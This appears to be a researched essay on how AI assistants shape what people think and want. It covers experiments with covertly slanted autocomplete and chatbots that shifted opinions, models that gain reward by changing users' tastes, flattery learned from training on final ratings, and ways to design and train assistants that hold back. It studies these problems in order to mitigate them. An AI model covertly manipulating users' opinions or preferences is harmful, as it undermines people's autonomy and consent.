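In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues reported what appears to be the first experiment on whether autocomplete could change people's opinions on a public issue. In it, 1,506 Americans each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. About 86% of the assistant's complete sentences supported that side.

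People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience partly explains this, since people who finished in less than 160 seconds were affected most. The effect was about half as large, but still clear, among people who spent four to six minutes writing.

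After writing, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant opposed, only 30% said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

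The experiment didn't measure people's opinions beforehand, and the suggestions might have worked simply by giving them arguments they hadn't heard.

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two preregistered experiments in *Science Advances* that addressed both problems, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. All participants then gave their opinions on testing, with questions about unrelated issues mixed in to hide the study's purpose.

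On a five-point scale, participants who wrote with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't fully explain the shift. The difference might come from working the arguments into one's own text, or from seeing each one when it was useful. Participants may also have skimmed the list.

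About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because these people weren't a random group. But people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely to disagree with them, which should have made a shift towards the suggested position harder to find.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some participants suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the model continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates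 the US Constitution. Participants who received suggestions moved from their original opinions towards the model's position, while those who wrote without suggestions did not.

The researchers expected a warning to help, because warnings have reduced the effects of misinformation in other studies. They told some participants that the suggestions were biased before they started, and told others right after they finished, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, so they had no reason to correct for its influence.

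Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may change their opinion to match what they have written, they may work out what they think from what they wrote, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to remember. Only the third can work through reading alone, so it applies most naturally to people who accepted no suggestions. But the other two could also apply to them if the suggestions influenced the sentences they typed themselves, as Bhat and colleagues found for topics. The experiments weren't designed to tell the three apart.

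In both studies of opinion, the researchers slanted the model on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to find out what was possible, and inserted hidden instructions partway through people's posts to stop the model from following the writer's view. Ordinary autocomplete may favour one side by accident, but probably less consistently. The tasks were short and people gave their opinions soon after writing, so neither study shows whether the shift in opinion lasted.

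### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a longer period and in more ordinary use, with a chatbot rather than autocomplete. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

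For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those other groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

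| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the true effect on the hypothetical vote could easily be zero. The researchers chose the topic because few people have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

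Even so, the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade anyone, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and began suggesting economic topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

The small effect can't be due only to how rarely persuasive conversations occurred. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received a persuasive conversation because of the hidden instructions moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open persuasive conversation. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive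 conversations as the third with the fewest, but the estimated effect on them was no larger.

Some people in the covert group noticed the persuasion. The group was 0.13 SD more inclined to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

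### Why the results differ

Writing one essay with slanted autocomplete moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, while eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot moved them by a twentieth of a point. The autocomplete result is close to the 0.49 points that Velez and colleagues found for a single open conversation, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different. In both the autocomplete study and the Velez study, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to spend several minutes on it.

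The time people spend on a subject seems to matter more than whether the persuasion is open. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions similar to those in the covert condition, but was told to present social media favourably. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion and not far from what Jakesch and colleagues found with autocomplete on the same subject. A slanted chatbot can therefore persuade people without telling them it is trying to, if they spend enough time on the subject.

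The timing of the survey may explain some of the difference. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations in the 24 hours before the survey had given the chatbot a chance to mention basic income, compared with 0.034 SD overall. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people chose to talk about different things from the rest. But the shift on social media was still 0.101 SD after three weeks, 60% of its original size, so fading alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

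Writing itself may also make people easier to influence. Someone writing an essay has to take a position and defend it in her own words, while someone asking a chatbot for help with her budget can skim past a sentence about basic income. Autocomplete had a stronger effect than a list of arguments, which is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies compared slanted autocomplete with a slanted chatbot on the same question.

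They also didn't test slanted autocomplete over weeks of ordinary email. I expect its effect on political opinions to be small, because people rarely write about politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Even a small effect could matter, since a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election. Effects on style could be much more common, because they don't depend on the subject people are writing about.

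The traveller's email to the airline is closer to the short experiments than to the eight-week one. The suggestion concerns the choice she is making, and she is putting her own position into words. She will also send the email within a minute or two, so the influence doesn't need to last. She may care more about her trip than participants cared about standardised testing, and if she already wants the later flight, she will probably ignore the suggestion. But if she is undecided, seeing "a full refund" suggested could lead her to choose it, and her email would then record a preference that the software had helped to create.

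Bhat and colleagues suggest using inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear. They would put suggestions that might change her argument in a less prominent place, such as a sidebar, and offer several alternatives. Naaman, who worked on both studies of opinion, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. An assistant helping with the traveller's email could wait until she had typed "refund" or "later flight" before offering to finish the sentence. If she seemed stuck, it could show her both options.

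## How acting on a prediction can change the preference

An assistant that handles someone's bookings and purchases for years has far more chances to influence her than a program that finishes one email. It also learns from her responses, which creates a feedback loop. The assistant acts on a prediction of what she wants, she gets used to the result, and the assistant treats her new habits as confirmation that the prediction was right.

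### Five cups of coffee

Suppose an assistant orders a man's drink every morning. At first, there is a 50% chance that he wants coffee and a 50% chance that he wants tea. The assistant guesses coffee and orders it every time, and each cup raises the chance that he will want coffee next time by 5 percentage points.

After five cups, the guess "coffee" is right 75% of the time, up from 50%, because drinking coffee has changed his preference. The assistant appears to have learned his taste but has learned nothing about him. If it had guessed tea, and tea had the same effect on him, "tea" would now be right 75% of the time.

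His record can't show this, because it contains no mornings on which he got tea. You would have to serve tea to a random selection of similar people and compare them with the rest, much as Instagram did when it randomly dropped half of its digests. Data about films and shops has a similar gap. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) points out that people choose what they expect to like and then rate what they chose.

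Ordinary feedback would correct the opposite mistake. If each cup made him more tired of coffee and lowered the chance that he wanted it by 5 percentage points, the guess would be right only 25% of the time after five cups, and the assistant would soon switch to tea. A system that learns from its results therefore drops self-defeating predictions but keeps self-fulfilling ones.

It is also unclear what has changed in him. He may have acquired a taste for coffee, which would be a real preference shift. He may still be indifferent but have stopped bothering to send it back. Or he may have tried good coffee for the first time and learned something true about what he likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods of learning people's preferences mix them up with beliefs, moods and biases.

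### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, says that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. That seems too strong, since a forecast changes nothing if nobody hears about it or acts on it.

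Machine learning normally assumes that the data stay the same whichever model you use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a function *D*(θ), which gives the data that people produce when a model with settings θ is in use. They then measure a model's error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single case *Z*, and E is the average over cases. A company usually doesn't know *D*, so it keeps retraining its model on the latest data. The model is "stable" once retraining no longer changes it, but even then it fits people as they are under its influence.

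We can adapt the paper's example of a biased coin to drinks. Suppose half the people in an office lean towards coffee and half towards tea. If the system did nothing, each would want their favoured drink with probability ½ + μ. The system forecasts ½ + θ, and acting on the forecast makes the true probability ½ + μ + εθ, so ε measures how strongly the forecast affects people. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3.

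| Model | Forecast for the favoured drink | How often people want it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before it affected anyone | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Retrained until stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Smallest error, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right on average, but without the model nobody would have wanted their favoured drink more than 60% of the time. The last row is more troubling because the system makes its smallest errors by overstating everyone's preferences. The exaggeration pushes people further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. Ordinary retraining stops at the second row, but a system that learned from the long-run results of its own forecasts could reach the last row without anyone having asked it to influence people.

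Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Even then, that model can be the one with the largest error, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

Checking calibration doesn't help much either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in what people do. Suppose a man's probability of wanting coffee each morning always equals the system's forecast. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% doesn't show which mornings he will want coffee, while a forecast of 100% is never wrong because it makes him want coffee. Horvitz's rule for deciding when to act needs calibrated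 probabilities, but if a system's own actions produced the calibration, the probabilities don't show what the person would otherwise have wanted.

The 2020 framework assumes that a given model has the same effect whenever you use it, so it can't describe a taste that develops through repeated exposure. It also deals mainly with prediction, and accurately predicting what people will accept doesn't necessarily make them better off.

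### When a system gains by changing people

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use a diagram of causes and effects to look for a system's motive to influence people. A system may have a "control incentive" over something if the system's decision affects that thing, which in turn affects what the system is rewarded for. The paper gives the example of a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks. The posts it selects affect users' opinions, which affect what they click, so the algorithm may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it might make users more emotional if that made their clicks easier to predict.

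The coffee assistant has the same incentive if it gets a point each time it orders a drink the man wants. Over ten mornings, ordering coffee every time earns 7.25 points on average, because the chance that he wants it rises from 50% on the first morning to 95% on the tenth. Alternating between coffee and tea earns only 4.75, because each drink makes him slightly less likely to want the other. The assistant therefore scores higher by making him more likely to want coffee.

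Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. In the same way, the coffee assistant would get half a point for any drink, whatever the man had come to like, so every sequence of ten drinks would earn 5 points. The predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions, so the researchers suggest training the model on data in which each user saw only one post. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the redesigned system may still influence people in a goal-directed way, depending on how its designers obtained the model of the user.

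The redesign can also remove the assistant's motive to change the man's taste without preventing the change. Suppose he had started with a 51% chance of wanting coffee. Coffee would be the better choice every morning judged by his original taste, so the assistant would always order it and his taste would shift just as far as before. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive to influence, which covers side effects like this one.

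### Which of a person's selves should judge

If an assistant can change what a person wants, its designers have to decide which of her preferences it should satisfy. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person has a separate set of ratings for each state of mind she could be in, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana rates being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Over ten days the totals are:

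| Whose ratings count | Never nudge | Nudge every day |
|---|---|---|
| Diana at the start | +100 | −1,000 |
| Diana as she is each day | +100 | +800 |
| Diana at the end | +100 | +1,000 |

The nudges are wrong by Diana's initial preferences but required by the other two standards. Many people would side with her trainer. But the same ratings also describe Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea of this beforehand but wants more conspiracy theories afterwards. Because the ratings are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only the ratings can permit what the trainer does to Diana and rule out what the AI does to Bob.

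The three standards give different results in the case of Derek, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

| Whose ratings count | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Derek at the start | Push him into poetry and keep him there |
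| Derek at each moment | Leave him alone |
| Derek at the end | Push him into poetry, then stop just before the end |

The last answer follows from the standard, though it looks strange. When the pushing stops, Derek goes back to admiring the poet's life and approves of having lived it.

An assistant judged by a person's initial preferences gets no credit for wearing down their objections. But it can make Derek miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has, and it has a reason to stop people from changing their minds, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Judging by current preferences takes account of what the person wants at each moment, but it permits an unwelcome change of preference if the person is pleased for long enough afterwards. With Diana's numbers, three days is long enough. Judging by final preferences permits almost anything that people end up approving of. Language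 models trained on people's ratings of finished answers are judged in a similar way, which may help explain why they learn to flatter.

The paper compares eight standards. The most cautious allows influence only if every self the person could become rates the result at least as highly as having no AI. That protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are very simple and assume that the AI knows how every possible self would rate everything. This strengthens the conclusion, because even an AI with perfect knowledge of people's preferences would have to choose among them.

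### Evidence that preferences shift

Just showing people a prediction can change the preferences they report. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments, two of which asked people to rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Participants' ratings moved towards the predicted ratings they had been shown. The effect grew in proportion to how far off the prediction was, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the number.

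Showing people a predicted rating can make the system look more accurate than it is, because their own ratings move towards the prediction. If ratings move 30% of the way, a viewer who would have given a programme three stars but sees a prediction of four will give it 3.3. The prediction then appears to be off by 0.7 stars when it was really off by one. We can't tell from her rating whether seeing the prediction made her enjoy the programme more or only changed the rating she gave.

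Such ratings are also hard to repair later. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting them by algorithm was very problematic, probably because the bias varies between people and items. Collecting ratings without showing a prediction is safer. An assistant could also ask people what they expect to like before showing its own guess, since *You Know What You Will Like* finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

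Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies. In the two that assigned a listener, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot or a human regardless of the answer, told them which they had, and gave them five minutes to talk by text. The main analysis covers 944 people.

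Only people who had asked for the AI rated it above a human listener, apart from a small difference in satisfaction. Another language model scored the transcripts and rated the chatbot just as empathetic towards people who hadn't asked for it, so the two groups' ratings probably differed because of how people experienced the replies.

Afterwards, participants said which kind of listener they would choose next time. The middle column below comes from adding up the sizes of the study's groups.

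| Assigned listener | Wanted the AI beforehand | Would choose the AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, whatever they wanted at first. People who talked to an AI did end up more willing than people who talked to a human, whether or not they had first asked for an AI. But most of that gap arose because the people who talked to a human became more inclined to choose a human, while the preferences of the AI group as a whole hardly changed.

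Some of these changes look like learning. People who talked to a human found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected, and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected.

The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and separately whether they would choose a human.

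| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But willingness to choose AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group, where only about 10% of conversations were about emotional support, as in the group assigned personal topics. Only the group assigned personal topics showed a clearly larger fall in willingness to choose a human than the non-personal group.

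These are survey answers, so we don't know whether anyone actually confided less in their friends. The study enrolled 2,539 people but analysed fewer than half of them, mostly because the others dropped out or didn't use the chatbot enough. People who disliked talking to it may have been more likely to drop out.

These two studies support the claim that what people receive changes what they want. Neither used a system that predicted what people wanted, acted on the prediction and then learned from the response. I don't know of an experiment that tests this whole loop in a personal assistant.

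### What later approval can prove

In the short experiments, most people afterward preferred the kind of listener they had been randomly assigned. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, and of those who talked to a human, 54.5% would choose a human. If an assistant had assigned the listeners based on its predictions, it could have taken both results as proof that its predictions were right.

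Suppose 95% of people approve afterwards when an assistant guesses their preference correctly, and 75% approve when it guesses wrongly, because they have got used to the result. If the guess had a 50% chance of being right, approval raises that to only 56%, while a complaint lowers it to 17%. An assistant should therefore change its estimate much more after a complaint than after approval.

Approval shows that a person is content with the result now, and it can give the assistant permission to do the same thing again. But it can't show that the prediction was right when the assistant made it, or that the assistant had permission at the time. It also doesn't show that this was the better option, unless we know how the person would have felt about the alternative. If a man approves of coffee after five cups but would have been just as happy after five cups of tea, his approval is no reason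 to have chosen coffee.

### Which influence is acceptable

A sceptic could reply that all help changes people. A good teacher changes what her students want to read, and nobody thinks she should have asked them to approve each book first. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, agree that not every change from a person's initial state should count as harm. People change even when nobody manipulates them, and many changes are good, as when a news service leaves its readers better informed. So we need a way to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

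Openness about influence matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Knowing about it gives them a chance to object. But open influence isn't necessarily weaker, as the experiments on persuasion and autocomplete showed, and being open about it doesn't make it good for them.

Being able to reverse a choice protects people less than it seems to. The man can always ask for tea tomorrow, but each coffee makes him less likely to want it. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, asking him again what he wants only confirms that he wants more conspiracy content. A better test is whether people keep getting real chances to choose differently. For example, the assistant could ask "Tea or coffee?" every few weeks, with neither option preselected.

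I think the best sign that influence is acceptable is that the person endorsed it before the system changed her. If Diana asks on Sunday for nudges on weekday evenings, the trainer doesn't have to guess which of her selves is right. Bob, however, never asked anyone to convert him. Advance endorsement lets us distinguish these two cases, which we couldn't do from the ratings, but only by adding a fact about what the person wants to become. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly.

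Endorsement also gives the earlier self power over the later one. Their paper opens with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that always obeyed the first instruction would never let her change her mind. Her endorsement should permit the influence without making it permanent. The assistant could remind her of her earlier request, then order the food if she still wants it. A vague endorsement, such as "help me be healthier", shouldn't permit every method.

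Designers could also penalise a system for changing people, as Carroll and other researchers proposed for recommender systems in 2022. Suppose the coffee assistant loses 0.1 points for each percentage point the man's taste has moved after ten mornings. Always ordering coffee moves his taste by 50 percentage points, so the assistant's score falls from 7.25 to 2.25. Alternating leaves his taste where it began and scores 4.75. A penalty below 0.05 points per percentage point would be too small to change the assistant's choice.

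The penalty needs a baseline. If the man had just joined an office where everybody drinks coffee, his taste might have shifted without the assistant, and a penalty measured from his starting point would encourage the assistant to give him tea to prevent that shift. The 2022 method instead tries to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without the recommender, which nobody can observe in people who are using it, as Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper. The researchers tested the method on simulated users and assumed that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula.

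Even with a perfect baseline, the penalty would apply to Diana's trainer as well as Bob's conspiracy feed, because both change people. Exempting only the changes a person asked for would fix this.

An easier way for an assistant to weaken the loop is to record who made each choice. If it has booked ten early flights for the traveller, it should give those bookings very little weight as evidence of her taste and keep them separate from the three she booked herself. It could also occasionally show her an early and a late flight side by side, with neither selected. Her choice might still reflect the habits she has formed, but it would be better evidence of what she wants now than all ten of the assistant's bookings.

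## Training a model to hold back

Developers can build many of these safeguards into the software around a model. But the model still has to decide, many times an hour, whether something is worth mentioning, and it learns how to do this in training. Dey and colleagues found that models often fail to check an uncertain preference unless told to.

### The behaviour two laboratories want

OpenAI's public Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it.

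Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Spec on learning what people want from conversations and memories. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and summarises other changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The two companies give broadly similar guidance:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated wishes | Use context and history as evidence, but don't overgeneralise from them | Infer deeper goals and implicit standards, but not "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants" |
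| Asking | Check if the user might not endorse the request on reflection, or might want a new opportunity | Ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", but not "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" |
| Side effects | Control and communicate them, unless the user explicitly overrides this | Avoid actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if asked |
| The person's own decisions | Help her reflect, but don't treat a predicted choice "as a decision the user has already made" | Voice concerns, then do it the way she wants |

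The Spec applies quite directly to the cancelled flight. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that the traveller would choose the earliest seat, she hasn't chosen it yet. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly discuss how to interpret a request, so their guidance is harder to apply when nobody has requested anything. Their closest example is a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug. Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any others it notices, since the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work. By analogy, Claude would tell the traveller about the cancellation and list other flights, but leave the booking to her.

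They also count excessive caution as a failure. They suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harmful AI assistants and the other about preachy or paternalistic ones. A good response would give neither reporter an example to use.

The companies differ more in their methods. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. The October update moved the rule about side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference. Letting users accept side effects in advance is a form of standing consent, but those effects can fall on people who never agreed to them, such as a friend who turns up to a dinner that the assistant has cancelled.

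Anthropic generally prefers to rely on a model's judgment rather than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are serious enough that people need to predict what the model will do, or when its judgment may be unreliable. Both reasons seem to apply when a model spends someone's money based on a guess about what they want.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Training data can have the same problem, since a model trained only on obvious emergencies and obvious nuisances learns little about the cases in between.

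### Teaching a model that silence can be right

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) created ProactiveBench, training and test data that several later projects have used. They first recorded real computer use, including typing, mouse movements and browsing. A language model then turned the records into short descriptions, such as a user opening a new tab and going to Google.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to generate scenarios in coding, writing and daily life, with the recorded events as a guide, and to simulate the user. During each scenario, an assistant either proposed a task or stayed silent. If the simulated user accepted a proposal, the assistant carried it out, which produced further events. This process gave 6,790 events for training, and the researchers collected another 233 for testing.

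Their scoring rule makes silence a possible correct answer:

*R* = 1 if the assistant makes an offer and the user accepts it, or if it makes no offer and the user needs no help

*R* = 0 otherwise

If only accepted offers scored a point, a model would learn to make an offer after every event, because it could never gain by staying silent. A rule that also gives a point for staying silent when no help is needed avoids this, but it treats an unwanted offer as being as bad as a missed need, since both score 0. If people accept offers when they need help and never otherwise, the best policy under this rule is to make an offer whenever the chance of need is above 50%. That threshold seems low for a message at three in the morning, which could wake the person.

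To find out which offers people would accept, Lu and colleagues had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept five. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal, rejecting all five if nothing suggested that the user needed help, and the majority view became the label.

The researchers used 1,640 of these labelled entries to train a judge, a small language model that imitates the annotators' decisions. They tested it on another 120, where it achieved an F1 score of 91.8%. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of a system's positive answers that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of true positives that it finds:

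F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A judge like this makes training much cheaper, because it can assess thousands of offers without a person reading them. But it learned from annotators who were judging offers made to other people. The annotators agreed with one another about 92% of the time, which doesn't show that they would have agreed with the user, since even patients' relatives often guess wrong about what the patient would want.

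The last step was fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make its responses more like those in the training examples. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 55.1% to 66.3%. A fine-tuned Qwen2-7B reached 66.5%, the highest score of any model the researchers tested at the time.

A model trained on ProactiveBench can learn when to offer help but not when it may act without asking, because the benchmark's assistant always waits for the user to accept before it carries out a task.

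### A small model that decides when to speak

A demonstration version of Lu and colleagues' assistant checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, whether to offer help. If the user doesn't want help at nearly all of those times, a false alarm rate of just 1% would produce more than two unwanted offers an hour. Running a language model for every check is also slow and expensive, especially when the assistant should usually do nothing.

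Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, used a separate model to decide when to act. This model has about 1.2 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion parameters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on an ordinary laptop.

Suppose the traveller reads the airline's email, looks up other flights and opens her calendar. The small model, which the researchers call a controller, represents these as three events in order. It links each event to the items involved, such as web pages or files, so two events that involve the same page are linked through that page. The controller passes information along these links three times, then estimates the probability that the latest event warrants help and scores how relevant each item is. If the probability is at least 50%, a language model receives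 her recent activity and up to 20 relevant items, and writes a suggestion.

Liu and colleagues tried the controller with 14 language models. It raised the F1 score of every one, by 16.7 points on average. Without it, the models had made opposite mistakes:

| Language model | Without the controller | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% recall, 15% precision | 97% recall, 57% precision |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% recall | Over 97% recall |
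| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% recall | Over 97% recall |

Qwen3-8B made far too many offers, while the other two missed many moments when help would have been welcome. Training models to speak less would therefore help some and make others worse.

The controller also did better than fine-tuning. It reached 72.1% with an ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 66.3% for the version that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned.

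However, better timing accounted for less than half of the improvement. When the researchers called the language model after every event but gave it the same list of items and the same prompt, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. The list and the prompt must account for most of the rest.

The training labels are also a weak guide to good timing. An event was labeled as calling for help if the data contained a suggested task for it, even if no separate record showed that anyone had accepted the task. The controller may therefore have learned partly when an earlier system tended to speak. Most moments in everyday life don't call for help, but most of the labels were positive, so Liu and colleagues had to give the positive examples less weight.

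### Learning individual preferences from simulated people

These methods teach a model when people in general want help. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training averages feedback from people whose preferences conflict. If 60% of travellers want to be woken to hear about a cancellation and 40% don't, a model that follows the average will wake all of them.

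Xuan and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,000 people, chosen to resemble the population in census data, as they went through a week of daily activities with an assistant. They sorted the simulated people's preferences into five categories: timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and context. For example, a person might want to hear about deliveries only after 6 p.m. on weekdays (timing), or want the assistant to always ask before spending more than $50 (autonomy).

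The researchers first fine-tuned an assistant on the simulated people to give it a reasonable starting point with new users. The assistant then adapts to each real user on her own device through activation steering, which changes the model's internal calculations as it runs, without changing its parameters. Steering can push the model towards shorter messages, for example, and the user's feedback determines the direction.

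In simulations, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more expensive method that trains a model to produce responses people rate highly. In a study of 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses. They also reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. This may be because the assistant was learning about them, but they may also have been getting used to it.

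A preference about autonomy concerns permission, so it needs different treatment from a preference for short messages. A $50 limit should be a rule the user sets, not something the model infers from her reactions.

### Needs that leave no record

In ProactiveBench, an annotator can mark silence as a mistake, but in ordinary use, an assistant gets feedback only when it does something the person notices. If the traveller's assistant doesn't tell her about a price drop, she can't complain, because she doesn't know the price fell.

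An assistant's acceptance rate leaves out the times a person needed help and the assistant stayed silent. Suppose it makes 60 offers in a month and the person accepts 45 of them, a rate of 75%. If she needed help on 55 other occasions and it offered none, it met fewer than half of her needs, and its records would not show the ones it missed.

Feedback also corrects excessive offers more reliably than excessive silence. For example, an assistant might stop making a type of offer if a person rejects the first three. Among people who would accept 60% of offers to look for a cheaper internet deal, 6.4% (0.4³) would reject the first three and permanently lose a service they usually want, because the assistant would never learn that it was wrong to stop. An assistant that overestimated a person's interest would keep making offers, and the person's rejections would correct it.

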